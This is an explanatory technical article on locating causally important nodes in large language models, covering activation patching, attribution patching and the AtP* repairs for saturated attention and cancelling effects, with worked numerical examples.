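# Finding the causally important nodes in a large language model, and bounding what the search missed

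## What counts as an important node, and what an exhaustive search costs

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Along the way, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of these internal computations. Much of this research begins with localisation, which means finding the few parts of the model that matter to a particular behaviour.

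Activation patching is the standard experiment for localisation. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the activation of a single part with its value from a different prompt, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records how much the prediction changes. This directly measures the part's causal effect, but requires one run of the model for each part tested. Since a large model can have billions of parts, researchers have developed faster methods for searching for the parts with the largest effects without patching every one, and for bounding what the search may have missed.

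### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

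A layer adds two kinds of output to the residual stream. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions. At every position, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head takes from each position, and the values contain the information it moves. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, which a matrix maps back into the residual stream.

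The rest comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

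A forward pass runs the whole model once, from tokens to logits. A backward pass applies the chain rule in the opposite direction to compute the derivative of a single output number with respect to every activation at once. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

### Patching one node

A node is any part of the computation that an experimenter can overwrite on its own, such as one neuron at one token position. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to find the important nodes with little compute, and one of their test cases will serve as a running example. The clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, is the line "City: Barcelona" followed by "Country:", and the correct next token is "Spain". The noise prompt, which supplies the replacement activations, has Beijing in place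 of Barcelona, and the correct next token is "China".

To patch a node n, the experimenter runs the model on the noise prompt and stores the activation of n. A run on the clean prompt gives the baseline value of the metric, the number that measures the behaviour. Then comes a second run on the clean prompt, in which the stored value replaces the activation of n and everything downstream recomputes. The effect of the node is the change in the metric:

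I(n) = L(M(clean | n ← n(noise))) − L(M(clean))

Here M is the model, L is the metric and the arrow stands for overwriting. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the correct token as L. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of "Spain" from 0.9 to 0.3. The metric rises from 0.11 to 1.20, so I(n) is about 1.1. A negative I(n) would mean that the patch made "Spain" more likely, so the node's clean value had been lowering its probability. The contribution c(n) is the absolute value of the effect, |I(n)|.

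A result from one pair of prompts may be a fluke, and researchers often want the effect over a whole distribution of pairs. I(n) is then the average effect over the pairs. If a node has an effect of +1 on one pair and −1 on another, c(n) is 0 when defined as the absolute value of the average, but 1 when defined as the average of the absolute values. Kramár and colleagues use the first definition formally, but they say in their appendix that they averaged the absolute values because positive and negative effects often cancelled across prompts. The two definitions agree for a single pair. Under either one, averaging lowers the score of a node that matters on only one prompt, and they found a few nodes that respond only to one particular name.

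The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) developed to measure how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version of it to trace factual recall to MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The same year, Wang and colleagues found a circuit (a subset of nodes that carries out a behaviour) in the small model GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) observed that papers tended to differ in how they made the second prompt and which metric they used, and showed that these choices change which parts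 come out as important.

### Choices that decide what is important

The experimenter must therefore settle several things before "important" has a meaning, beginning with the size of a node. Kramár and colleagues use small nodes. In one set of experiments, each node is an MLP neuron at one token position. In another, each node is the query, key, value or output of an attention head at one token position, with the output read before the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. A node can also be much larger, such as the entire residual stream at one position, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with large nodes and moving to smaller ones. Neurons may not be the right nodes to end with, because a single neuron may be active for several unrelated concepts. Some researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder,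 to split activations into more specific features, which can then serve as the nodes.

The noise prompt matters at least as much, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" identifies the nodes that handle the landmark. Using activations from an Italian translation of the original prompt instead identifies the nodes that represent the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. In the Barcelona example, both prompts have the same format and require a country as the answer. A node that only makes the answer a country has nearly the same activation on both, so its measured effect will be close to zero even though the model could not answer without it. Kramár and colleagues also tried a pair of unrelated snippets of text, where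 almost everything differs, so the effects are unspecific.

Some early work used no second prompt and instead added random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the tokens for similar ones, using factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Random noise gave a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16. With swapped tokens, the peak nearly disappeared. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with random noise. They suspect that the noise puts the model in states that real text never produces, though they call their evidence tentative, and they recommend swapping tokens.

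The measured importance of a node also depends on the metric. A fall in the probability of "Spain" from 0.9 to 0.3 and a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 are the same change in log probability, about 1.1, but in plain probability the second fall is thirty times smaller. This matters most for nodes that push against the correct answer, since a probability already near zero has little room to fall. In the GPT-2 circuit of Wang and colleagues, one group of heads raises the score of the correct name and an opposing group lowers it. When Zhang and Nanda patched with swapped tokens, the probability metric detected only one of the two opposing heads, while the logit difference (the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one) detected both. They prefer the logit difference for that reason. But it depends on the choice of wrong answer, as Kramár and colleagues point out, and that choice may be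 arbitrary when the noise prompt has several plausible continuations.

Readers most easily overlook the choice of patch direction. The procedure above is noising, which puts noise activations into the clean run to find which nodes break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the noise run to find which nodes restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that the two methods can find different nodes. Suppose node C is active only if both A and B are active. Noising either A or B switches C off, so noising finds all three nodes. Denoising A or B alone has no effect because the other still has its noise value, so denoising finds only C. If C instead needs just one of A and B, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

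Kramár and colleagues use noising, as do the formulas here. Usage still varies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, defines activation patching as denoising, while *reward-lens* (2026), on a software library for interpretability, uses noising by default. Anyone comparing two lists of important nodes should first check which patching direction each one used.

### Counting the forward passes

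Once these choices are fixed, an exhaustive search means patching every node and sorting the results. The number of neuron nodes is the number of layers times the neurons per layer times the token positions. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, gives dimensions that match this count. The model has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and each MLP has four times that many neurons, or 32,768.

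The Barcelona experiments used Pythia-12B, the largest of a family of open models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 layers with 40 attention heads each, and the configuration file on Hugging Face lists 20,480 neurons per layer. The input has seven tokens: a start-of-sequence marker, "City", a colon, "Barcelona", a line break, "Country" and another colon. The attention counts below include four nodes for each head at each token position.

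| Model and prompt | Layers | Neurons per layer | Heads per layer | Tokens | Neuron nodes | Attention nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B, long prompt | 80 | 32,768 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,684,354,560 | 20,971,520 |
| Pythia-12B, Barcelona prompt | 36 | 20,480 | 40 | 7 | 5,160,960 | 40,320 |

Some of these nodes don't need to be patched. Attention runs only backwards along the text, so every activation at the three positions before "Barcelona" is identical in the two runs, and patching it changes nothing. That leaves about 2.9 million neuron nodes on the short prompt. Three million or even five million passes over seven tokens is a manageable amount of computing, so short prompts are useful for research on search methods. Researchers can patch every node to find the true ranking, then measure how well a faster method recovers it.

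The search takes far more compute on the long prompt. Patching all 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla means running about 2.7 trillion tokens through the model. Its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, and training requires a forward and a backward pass per token, which Nanda estimates take as much compute as three forward passes. The search would take roughly two thirds of the compute used to train the model. An efficient implementation could reuse the clean run for all layers below the patched node and all tokens before it, which might reduce the search to a sixth of the training compute. These figures are for one pair of prompts. Searching over a distribution multiplies them by the number of pairs, which is 120 even in the reduced version of the Wang task that Kramár and colleagues built from six names.

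### Estimate everything, verify the top

Researchers can reduce the computation by splitting the search into two stages. They first estimate c(n) for every node with a fast method such as attribution patching, which uses gradients instead of separate runs. They then patch the nodes individually, starting with the largest estimate, and stop when the compute budget runs out. Kramár and colleagues call this second stage verification. The total computation is that of the estimates plus one forward pass per verified node and prompt pair. This approach is useful because researchers usually want a small set of top nodes, not the exact effect of every neuron.

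Under this arrangement, the estimate's two possible errors have very different consequences. A false positive is a node with a high estimate and a negligible true effect, and verification exposes it with one forward pass. If 900 out of 1,000 verifications on the Barcelona prompt were wasted on false positives, the search would still yield 100 nodes with measured effects, and the 1,000 verifications would amount to only 0.02 per cent of the exhaustive search. Kramár and colleagues did not count false positives because verification removes them. However, enough false positives near the top of the list would use up the verification budget before the search reached the important nodes.

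A false negative is a node with a large true effect that the estimate ranks too low for anyone to verify. If one of the ten most important neurons sits at position two million on the list, the search reaches it only after two million forward passes, nearly 40 per cent of an exhaustive search. If the search stops before then, nothing in the verified results shows that the neuron is missing. When Nanda proposed using gradient estimates as a heuristic, he argued that overlooking an important component matters far more than flagging an unimportant one. For nodes that haven't been verified, a researcher has to rely on the quality of the estimate or on a separate measurement of what the search could have missed. Even perfect estimates of c(n) could miss a node that matters, because c(n) can itself be small for such a node, as when a second node compensates as soon as the first is patched.

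## Estimating every node's effect from one backward pass

Attribution patching (AtP) is the usual way to estimate each node's effect in the first stage of this search. It uses the derivative of the metric with respect to each node's activation, and one backward pass gives all of these derivatives. Nanda proposed it for language models in a project he began at Anthropic. Kramár et al. trace the underlying approximation to Figurnov et al. (2016) and Molchanov et al. (2017).

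### From a patch to a derivative

For a single node n, let f(a) be the value of the metric when the experimenter sets the activation of n to a and everything downstream in the clean run recomputes. The baseline is f(n(clean)) and the patched value is f(n(noise)), so the effect is the difference between two values of one function:

I(n) = f(n(noise)) − f(n(clean))

A first-order Taylor expansion avoids a separate forward pass for each node by replacing f with its tangent at the clean activation, the straight line that has the same value and slope there. Along a straight line, the change is the distance moved times the slope:

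Î(n) = (n(noise) − n(clean)) · ∂L(M(clean))/∂n

The hat marks an estimate. For a neuron, both factors are single numbers. For a vector such as a query, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

Every value in the formula comes from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward pass on the noise prompt stores n(noise) for every node. The forward pass on the clean prompt stores n(clean) for every node and the intermediate values that the chain rule needs. The backward pass starts from the metric on the clean prompt and stores its derivative at every node.

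The compute needed doesn't grow with the number of nodes because the backward pass goes through each layer once, reusing the derivatives from later layers to compute those for earlier ones. After that, each activation needs only a subtraction and a multiplication, which take almost no time compared with the model's matrix multiplications. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, estimating the effects of all 5,160,960 neuron nodes on the Barcelona prompt takes about as much as four forward passes per prompt pair. Nanda calculates that AtP takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching to cover every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

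A small invented example shows what the approximation gets right and wrong. Suppose "Spain" and "China" are the only possible next tokens on the Barcelona prompt. The metric is then L = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China". If the clean probability of "Spain" is 0.9, then z = 2.2 and the slope of L with respect to z is −0.1. Three neurons, A, B and C, feed directly into z. Each unit of activation in A or C adds 1 to z, and each unit in B subtracts 0.5.

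| Neuron | Clean activation | Noise activation | Derivative of L | Estimate Î | True effect I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

The estimate for B is nearly exact because patching B barely moves z. A and C get estimates of the same size, but A's true effect is almost four times C's, because L becomes steeper as "Spain" loses probability and flatter as it gains. All of this error comes from the final softmax, so all three estimates would be exact if the metric were z itself. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference might favour AtP for this reason.

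Nanda's original version runs in the denoising direction, so it multiplies (n(clean) − n(noise)) by the gradient from the noise run. Both directions take the same amount of compute, but a score from one is not simply the negative of a score from the other.

With more than one prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, as they did for the true effects. Signed estimates can cancel even where the true effects don't. For example, if a node has true effects of +1.0 and −0.2 on two pairs, the signed average is 0.4, but AtP might estimate +0.3 and −0.3, which average to zero. Averaging absolute values may add false positives, but it keeps such a node from dropping to the bottom of the list.

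### Where a straight line fits

The model as a whole is far from linear, so the approximation depends on each patch being a small change. Nanda tested AtP on GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues. AtP agreed well with patching for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values. It also worked for the outputs of most whole layers, but did badly for the residual stream and the first MLP.

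Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for different kinds of node in Pythia-410M. The median relative error was 4.1 per cent for attention heads and 45.4 per cent for the residual stream. For MLP neurons, it was 35.2 per cent when they read the activation before the neuron's nonlinear function and 4.3 per cent when they read it after. Patching a neuron gives the same result at either point, because the value before the function determines the value after it. But an estimate made before the function must also approximate the function by a straight line, which can be badly wrong where the function is flat (saturation). Kramár and colleagues therefore define their neuron nodes after the nonlinear function.

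Splitting a large node into smaller ones also makes AtP's estimates more accurate. Zhang and Wang used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at two layers of GPT-2 Small into features. Across the roughly 2,500 features per layer that had a measurable effect, the correlation between AtP and exact patching was above 0.999.

These errors on large nodes are less of a problem for the search than they seem, because there are few large nodes. The residual stream of Pythia-12B, read once per layer and position on the seven-token Barcelona prompt, gives 252 nodes, so a researcher can patch them all.

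Layer normalisation causes much of the trouble with the residual stream. Before an attention layer or an MLP uses the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and rescales the vector to a fixed length, so only its direction affects what follows. Nanda worked out that normalisation acts like division by a constant, which is linear, when a patch moves the stream at right angles to its clean value. If the patch instead moves the stream along its own direction, the derivative is zero because the rescaling cancels the change.

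In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost at right angles, so patching one head's output usually causes no difficulty. But replacing the entire stream removes the clean vector, which is a change along that vector's own direction and therefore contributes nothing to the estimate.

Suppose the metric is the logit difference and, in the stream after the last layer, the clean vector gives +3 and the noise vector gives −3. Suppose also that the two vectors are equally long and at right angles. Replacing the clean vector with the noise vector changes the metric by −6, but AtP estimates −3 because it includes the effect of adding the noise vector but not of removing the clean one. Nanda had expected patches this close to the output to be almost perfectly linear, and he found the failure surprising.

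He suggests treating the denominator of the normalisation (the number that the model divides the vector by) as a constant, fixed at its value in the unpatched run, so that the backward pass doesn't differentiate through it. In the example, this gives the exact answer of −6.

More generally, if the clean and noise vectors are equally long and the angle between them is θ, the ordinary derivative misses a share 1 − cos θ of the clean vector's contribution. That share is negligible at small angles and reaches 100% at 90 degrees, while the frozen version is exact at any angle. Freezing therefore helps most when the two vectors point in very different directions, but it makes the estimate worse when they differ mainly in length. For example, if the noise vector were twice the clean vector, the true change would be zero and the frozen estimate would be +3. Nanda thinks freezing is justified if the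 model doesn't use normalisation as part of its computation, and he leaves open whether models do.

### Scoring connections instead of nodes

To learn how the parts of a circuit connect, researchers can patch an edge, the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. This changes what the later component receives and leaves the earlier component's output unchanged everywhere else. There are many more edges than components, so patching every edge is even less practical than patching every component.

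*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the same linear approximation to edges. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the metric has the same derivative with respect to every edge that enters that input, and one backward pass is still enough. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output times the derivative at the receiver's input. The edges with the highest absolute scores form the proposed circuit.

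Edge attribution patching was tested on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit. The main competitor, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), patches edges in separate runs and removes the ones that matter little. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit better on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third.

AtP fails when the metric is KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones, so it is at its minimum, zero, on the unpatched clean run. Its gradient there is also zero, so AtP estimates that every node and edge has zero effect.

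### Measured agreement with exact patching

AtP recovered circuits well, but its individual scores could be inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching on the docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function. Exact patching explained little of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that AtP overestimates effects by roughly a factor of two.

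The two figures support a weaker conclusion. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals the correlation, here about 0.52, times the ratio of the two spreads. If they fitted such a line, the estimates and the true effects had almost the same spread, so the low slope mostly reflects scatter. The overestimation is clearer for the outliers they examined individually. Those edges all start at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved gradually from clean to noise. Nanda had guessed that AtP would fail at the embeddings, because tokens are discrete and the points between two of them may not be meaningful inputs.

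Later measurements range from almost perfect agreement to none.

| Study and model | Nodes | Metric | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues, four-layer model | Edges | Logit difference | R² = 0.27 |
| Zhang and Wang, Pythia-410M, swapped names | 384 attention heads | Log probability | τ = 0.35 |
| Zhang and Wang, Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 208 attention heads | Log probability | τ = 0.72 |
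| Wulff and Cangelosi, GR00T N1.7 | Outputs of whole attention layers | Error in predicted robot movement | r = 0.946 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi, π0.5 | Outputs of whole attention layers | Error in predicted robot movement | r = 0.089 |

Values of these statistics can't be compared directly. Kendall's τ, which Zhang and Wang report, depends only on how each method ranks the nodes. It is the share of node pairs that both methods rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways, so 0.35 means agreement on about 68 per cent of pairs and 0.72 on 86 per cent. The correlation coefficient r also depends on the size of the effects, and a few large ones can dominate it.

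Neither statistic measures how well AtP finds the top nodes, which is what matters for the search. Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts had the highest τ in Zhang and Wang's comparison, yet AtP's top five heads for a prompt included, on average, only 47 per cent of the true top five. On the name task in GPT-2, τ was lower, at 0.57, but the overlap was 88 per cent. The τ values come from scores averaged over prompts, which hides errors on single prompts. The tasks also used different corruptions. The name task swaps one name for another, while the factual prompts had their third token replaced with a random one, which can move activations much further.

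Even on the name task, AtP badly underestimated head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which helps detect that a name has appeared before. The head ranks seventh of 144 by true effect, but AtP estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who verified only AtP's top 20 heads would have missed it.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports the widest gap between AtP and exact patching, in a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and compared the two methods on a subset of layers. The methods agreed closely for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 but showed no significant correlation for π0.5 (p = 0.49). For directional changes, AtP's estimates for π0.5 were near zero or slightly positive at four layers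 where the true effects were strongly negative and tens of times larger in magnitude. Excluding those changes raised the correlation to only r = 0.097.

Wulff and Cangelosi used the same kind of node, metric and set of altered instructions for both models, so node size can't explain this gap. The models differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the part that plans movements. In π0.5, that part shares its attention layers with the vision-language model, while GR00T N1.7 has separate layers for bringing in the instruction. The experiment can't show which difference matters. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that good agreement in one architecture is no reason to expect it in another. A researcher working with an unfamiliar model can check the agreement by patching nodes sampled from the whole ranking, not only from the top.

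## Two reasons the gradient estimate misses nodes, and the AtP* repairs

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives in AtP, saturation and cancellation. Saturation occurs when the derivative is close to zero at the clean activation even though the patch moves the activation far enough to have a large effect. Cancellation occurs when a node affects the metric along several routes with opposite signs, so a small error on one route can wipe out most of the estimated total. They repair saturation with the QK fix and cancellation with GradDrop, and they call AtP with both repairs AtP*.

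### Saturated attention

Saturation is most serious for queries and keys, because they feed directly into the softmax that produces the attention weights. Suppose that, at the last token of the Barcelona prompt, a head gives "Barcelona" an attention weight w of 0.999. Patching the key at "Barcelona" changes only one of the softmax's input scores, so the weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1. Its slope is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when w is 0.999.

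If the patch lowers the score by 10, the odds of 999 to 1 shrink by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The weight drops from 0.999 to 0.043, a fall of 0.956. The linear estimate multiplies the slope by 10 and gets a fall of 0.010, which is almost a hundred times too small.

| Fall in the score | Exact fall in the weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
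| 7 | 0.522 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.010 |

The same error occurs at the other end of the curve, where a weight of 0.001 rises by 0.956 if its score increases by 10. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large once its score increases by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

The curve flattens quickly as a head concentrates on one token. If the highest score exceeds every other score by Δ, the slope of the top weight with respect to any other score is at most e^(−Δ), according to a lemma in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026). This flattening also causes problems in training, where *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) attributes slow learning to vanishing softmax derivatives.

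*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that saturation affects any attribution method that relies only on the slope at one point. In the example, the slope is the same whether the patch lowers the score by 1 or by 10, so it can't show that lowering it by 10 moves the head's attention away from "Barcelona". Methods that score edges use the same kind of derivative, and *EAP-GP* (2025) describes saturation as a source of error in those methods too.

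### Recomputing the attention weights

When a query or key is patched, the QK fix computes the resulting attention weights exactly and uses AtP's linear approximation only for the rest of the model.

For a query node n, let A be the vector of weights that the query gives to its own position and all earlier ones. The noise run supplies the patched query and the clean run supplies the keys. Combining them gives A(patch), and the estimate is

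Î(n) = (A(patch) − A(clean)) · ∂L(M(clean))/∂A

The backward pass that AtP already uses also gives the derivative with respect to A. In the example, suppose this derivative is −1 for the weight on "Barcelona" and 0 for the other weights. AtP estimates an effect of +0.010, while the QK fix estimates +0.956. The QK fix's estimate is exact if the rest of the model is linear.

A key takes more work because it affects the attention weights at its own position and at every later one. The estimate for the key at position t adds the contributions of all these queries:

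Î(key t) = Σ over queries q of (A_q(patch t) − A_q(clean)) · ∂L(M(clean))/∂A_q

With T tokens in the prompt, there are T keys to patch. Each one can affect up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights to recompute. The obvious method therefore takes on the order of T³ operations per head.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using a property of the softmax. When only the score at position t changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight at t determines all the rest. Let w_t be the clean weight at t and Δs the change in its score. The new weight is

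w_t′ = σ(log(w_t/(1 − w_t)) + Δs)

where σ is the sigmoid function. If g_k is the derivative of the metric with respect to the weight at position k, the contribution of this query to the key's estimate simplifies to

(w_t′ − w_t)/(1 − w_t) × (g_t − b), with b = Σ over k of w_k g_k

The value of b is the same for every key, so the program computes it once per query. Each query-key pair then takes a fixed number of operations. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, this cuts the work by a factor of roughly a thousand. Dividing by 1 − w_t can cause overflow, because this number is close to zero for the saturated heads that the fix is meant for, so Kramár and colleagues do that part of the calculation with logarithms.

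For all heads and positions, the query and key corrections each take about as much compute as the attention calculations of one forward pass. A full forward pass also includes the MLPs, so the two corrections together take less compute than two forward passes. AtP itself takes as much as about four, so the total is less than six.

The estimates for values and head outputs stay the same, because these nodes enter the computation after the softmax. The QK fix also keeps the linear approximation for everything after the attention weights, and Zhang and Wang argue that the downstream network causes most of AtP's error.

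A small derivative at a query or key doesn't always mean AtP has missed something. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a different cause, attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions with identical values. Lowering one score moves weight to the other position and leaves the head's output unchanged, so the derivative and the true effect of the patch are both zero. The QK fix also correctly gives zero, because the two positions matter only jointly.

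To estimate such joint effects, Edin and colleagues compute the softmax derivatives in the backward pass at a higher temperature, which means dividing all the scores by a number greater than 1. This makes the weights more even and the curve less flat, so it also reduces the error from saturation, but it is less accurate than recomputing the weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) lists a temperature of 2. In the 0.999 example, with only one other position to attend to, that temperature increases the estimated fall from 0.010 to 0.149, still far below the exact fall of 0.956.

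### Effects that cancel

A node can affect the output directly, when its contribution travels along the residual stream to the end of the model without passing through any later layer. It can also have an indirect effect, by changing what later layers compute. The total effect is the sum of the two:

I(n) = I_direct(n) + I_indirect(n)

A node's direct and indirect effects often have opposite signs if later layers compensate for the patched component, a behaviour that McGrath and colleagues studied in 2023. Suppose a node has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its total effect is +0.10. The indirect effect is harder to approximate because it passes through more nonlinear functions. If AtP gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, its estimate of the total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

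An error of 10 per cent in the other direction would give 0.19, which is too high but harmless to the search. The problem arises because two large effects nearly cancel. If the effects were +1.00 and +0.90, the same 10 per cent error would change the total from 1.90 to 1.99 and hardly affect the ranking.

Unlike saturation, cancellation can affect any kind of node. The QK fix can't correct it in general, because the error may arise many layers after the patched node.

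### GradDrop

GradDrop breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass. For each layer ℓ, it zeroes the derivative with respect to everything the layer adds to the residual stream, which is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. This removes all routes through layer ℓ from the estimate and keeps the rest.

Let Î_ℓ(n) be the AtP estimate for node n with layer ℓ dropped, and let D be the number of layers. For one pair of prompts, the GradDrop estimate is

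ĉ(n) = (|Î_1(n)| + |Î_2(n)| + … + |Î_D(n)|) / (D − 1)

One of the D terms in the sum is always zero, because a node can reach the output only through the output of its own layer, and dropping that layer removes the node's whole effect. Dividing by D − 1 corrects for this, so a node with only a direct effect gets the same score as before.

If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer, the estimates for the 36 layers of Pythia-12B are as follows.

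| Dropped layer | Number of layers | Size of each estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own layer | 1 | 0 |
| The layer with the indirect effect | 1 | 1.00 |
| All other layers | 34 | 0.01 |

The sum is 1.34, and dividing it by 35 gives 0.038. This is well below the true effect of 0.10 but almost four times the original estimate, which may be enough to move the node into the part of the list that a researcher verifies. The improvement would be smaller in a deeper model, because the one layer that reveals the cancellation would have less weight in the average. With 80 layers, the same node's estimate would be 0.023.

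GradDrop needs no extra forward passes, because all the backward passes start from the same clean run. It also combines easily with the QK fix, because the changes in the attention weights are the same whichever layer is dropped, and only the derivatives that multiply them need recomputing.

The 36 extra backward passes still take substantial compute, as much as verifying 72 nodes, because each is equivalent to two forward passes. Dropping a layer doesn't affect the derivatives at later layers, so an efficient program can reuse those derivatives and recompute only the earlier ones. This cuts the work to the equivalent of (D + 1)/2 full backward passes, or 37 forward passes for Pythia-12B. That adds little for someone verifying thousands of nodes, but a lot for someone who wants only the top ten. When there are no cancelling nodes to recover, AtP* can therefore take more compute than AtP with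 the QK fix alone.

### What GradDrop should do, and whether it must

Kramár and colleagues set out three properties that GradDrop should have, and their arguments for them differ in strength.

GradDrop could create new false negatives if it made estimates much smaller than AtP's. If only K later layers matter to a node, dropping any of the other D − K − 1 layers, not counting the node's own, leaves its estimate unchanged. The GradDrop score is therefore at least (D − K − 1)/(D − 1) times the AtP score. With 36 layers and K = 5, this lower bound is 86 per cent of the AtP score. The bound is proved, but it is useful only if K is small. To argue that it is, Kramár and colleagues rely on the claim that most nodes' effects are approximately independent of most layers, citing 2016 work on residual networks by Veit and colleagues.

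The estimate should also not usually become much larger than AtP's, because too many false positives would use up the verification budget. They derive an upper limit on the increase that depends on how much the effects along separate routes cancel. With the same 36 layers and K = 5, the estimate can triple only if the absolute effects along all routes sum to at least 15 times the AtP estimate. They consider a more than threefold increase possible but generally unlikely, and offer no proof.

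Some increases will be false positives. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect really is −1.00, the true total is zero, but GradDrop gives the node a score of 1/35, or 0.029, when the indirect route runs through one layer. GradDrop raises the score whether the cancellation is genuine or caused by an approximation error, so the node has to be patched to find out which it is.

The remaining property, which is the purpose of the method, is that GradDrop should significantly raise an AtP estimate that cancellation has made much too small. Kramár and colleagues can show this if every indirect route passes through exactly one later layer. The changes caused by dropping the layers then add up to the whole indirect effect, so they can't all be small. This holds however many layers share the effect. If ten layers each carried −0.099 of the estimated −0.99, GradDrop would still give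 0.038.

The argument can fail when routes pass through several layers. Suppose a node has an estimated direct effect of +1.00, and two later layers, A and B, add −0.99 through A alone, −0.99 through B alone, and +0.99 through A and then B. The total is 0.01. Dropping A removes the route through A alone and the route through both layers, whose contributions cancel, so the estimate is still 0.01. Dropping B has the same result. This could happen if each layer could offset the node's effect on its own, leaving little for B to offset after A. GradDrop would then leave the node's estimate at 0.01, however many backward passes it ran.

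Kramár and colleagues call such a failure "possible but intuitively unlikely". They justify GradDrop by their experiments, in which it consistently reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### Evidence from Pythia-12B

To see which nodes AtP missed, Kramár and colleagues patched every attention node on the Barcelona prompt and plotted each node's true rank against its AtP rank. Many nodes with large true effects had low AtP ranks, especially queries and keys. The plot also showed that patching many of the missed queries and keys caused large changes in the attention weights, as saturation would predict.

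In the same plot with the QK fix, many of these false negatives moved up to ranks closer to their true ones. Adding GradDrop improved the ranking further, but most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the QK fix.

GradDrop made the clearer difference for MLP neurons, which don't feed directly into an attention softmax, and substantially raised the ranks of the largest false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused these false negatives, Kramár and colleagues calculated each neuron's direct-effect ratio, the magnitude of its direct effect divided by that of its total effect. In the earlier example, this would be 1.00/0.10 = 10. A ratio above 1 means that the indirect effect opposes the direct effect and either offsets part of it or outweighs it.

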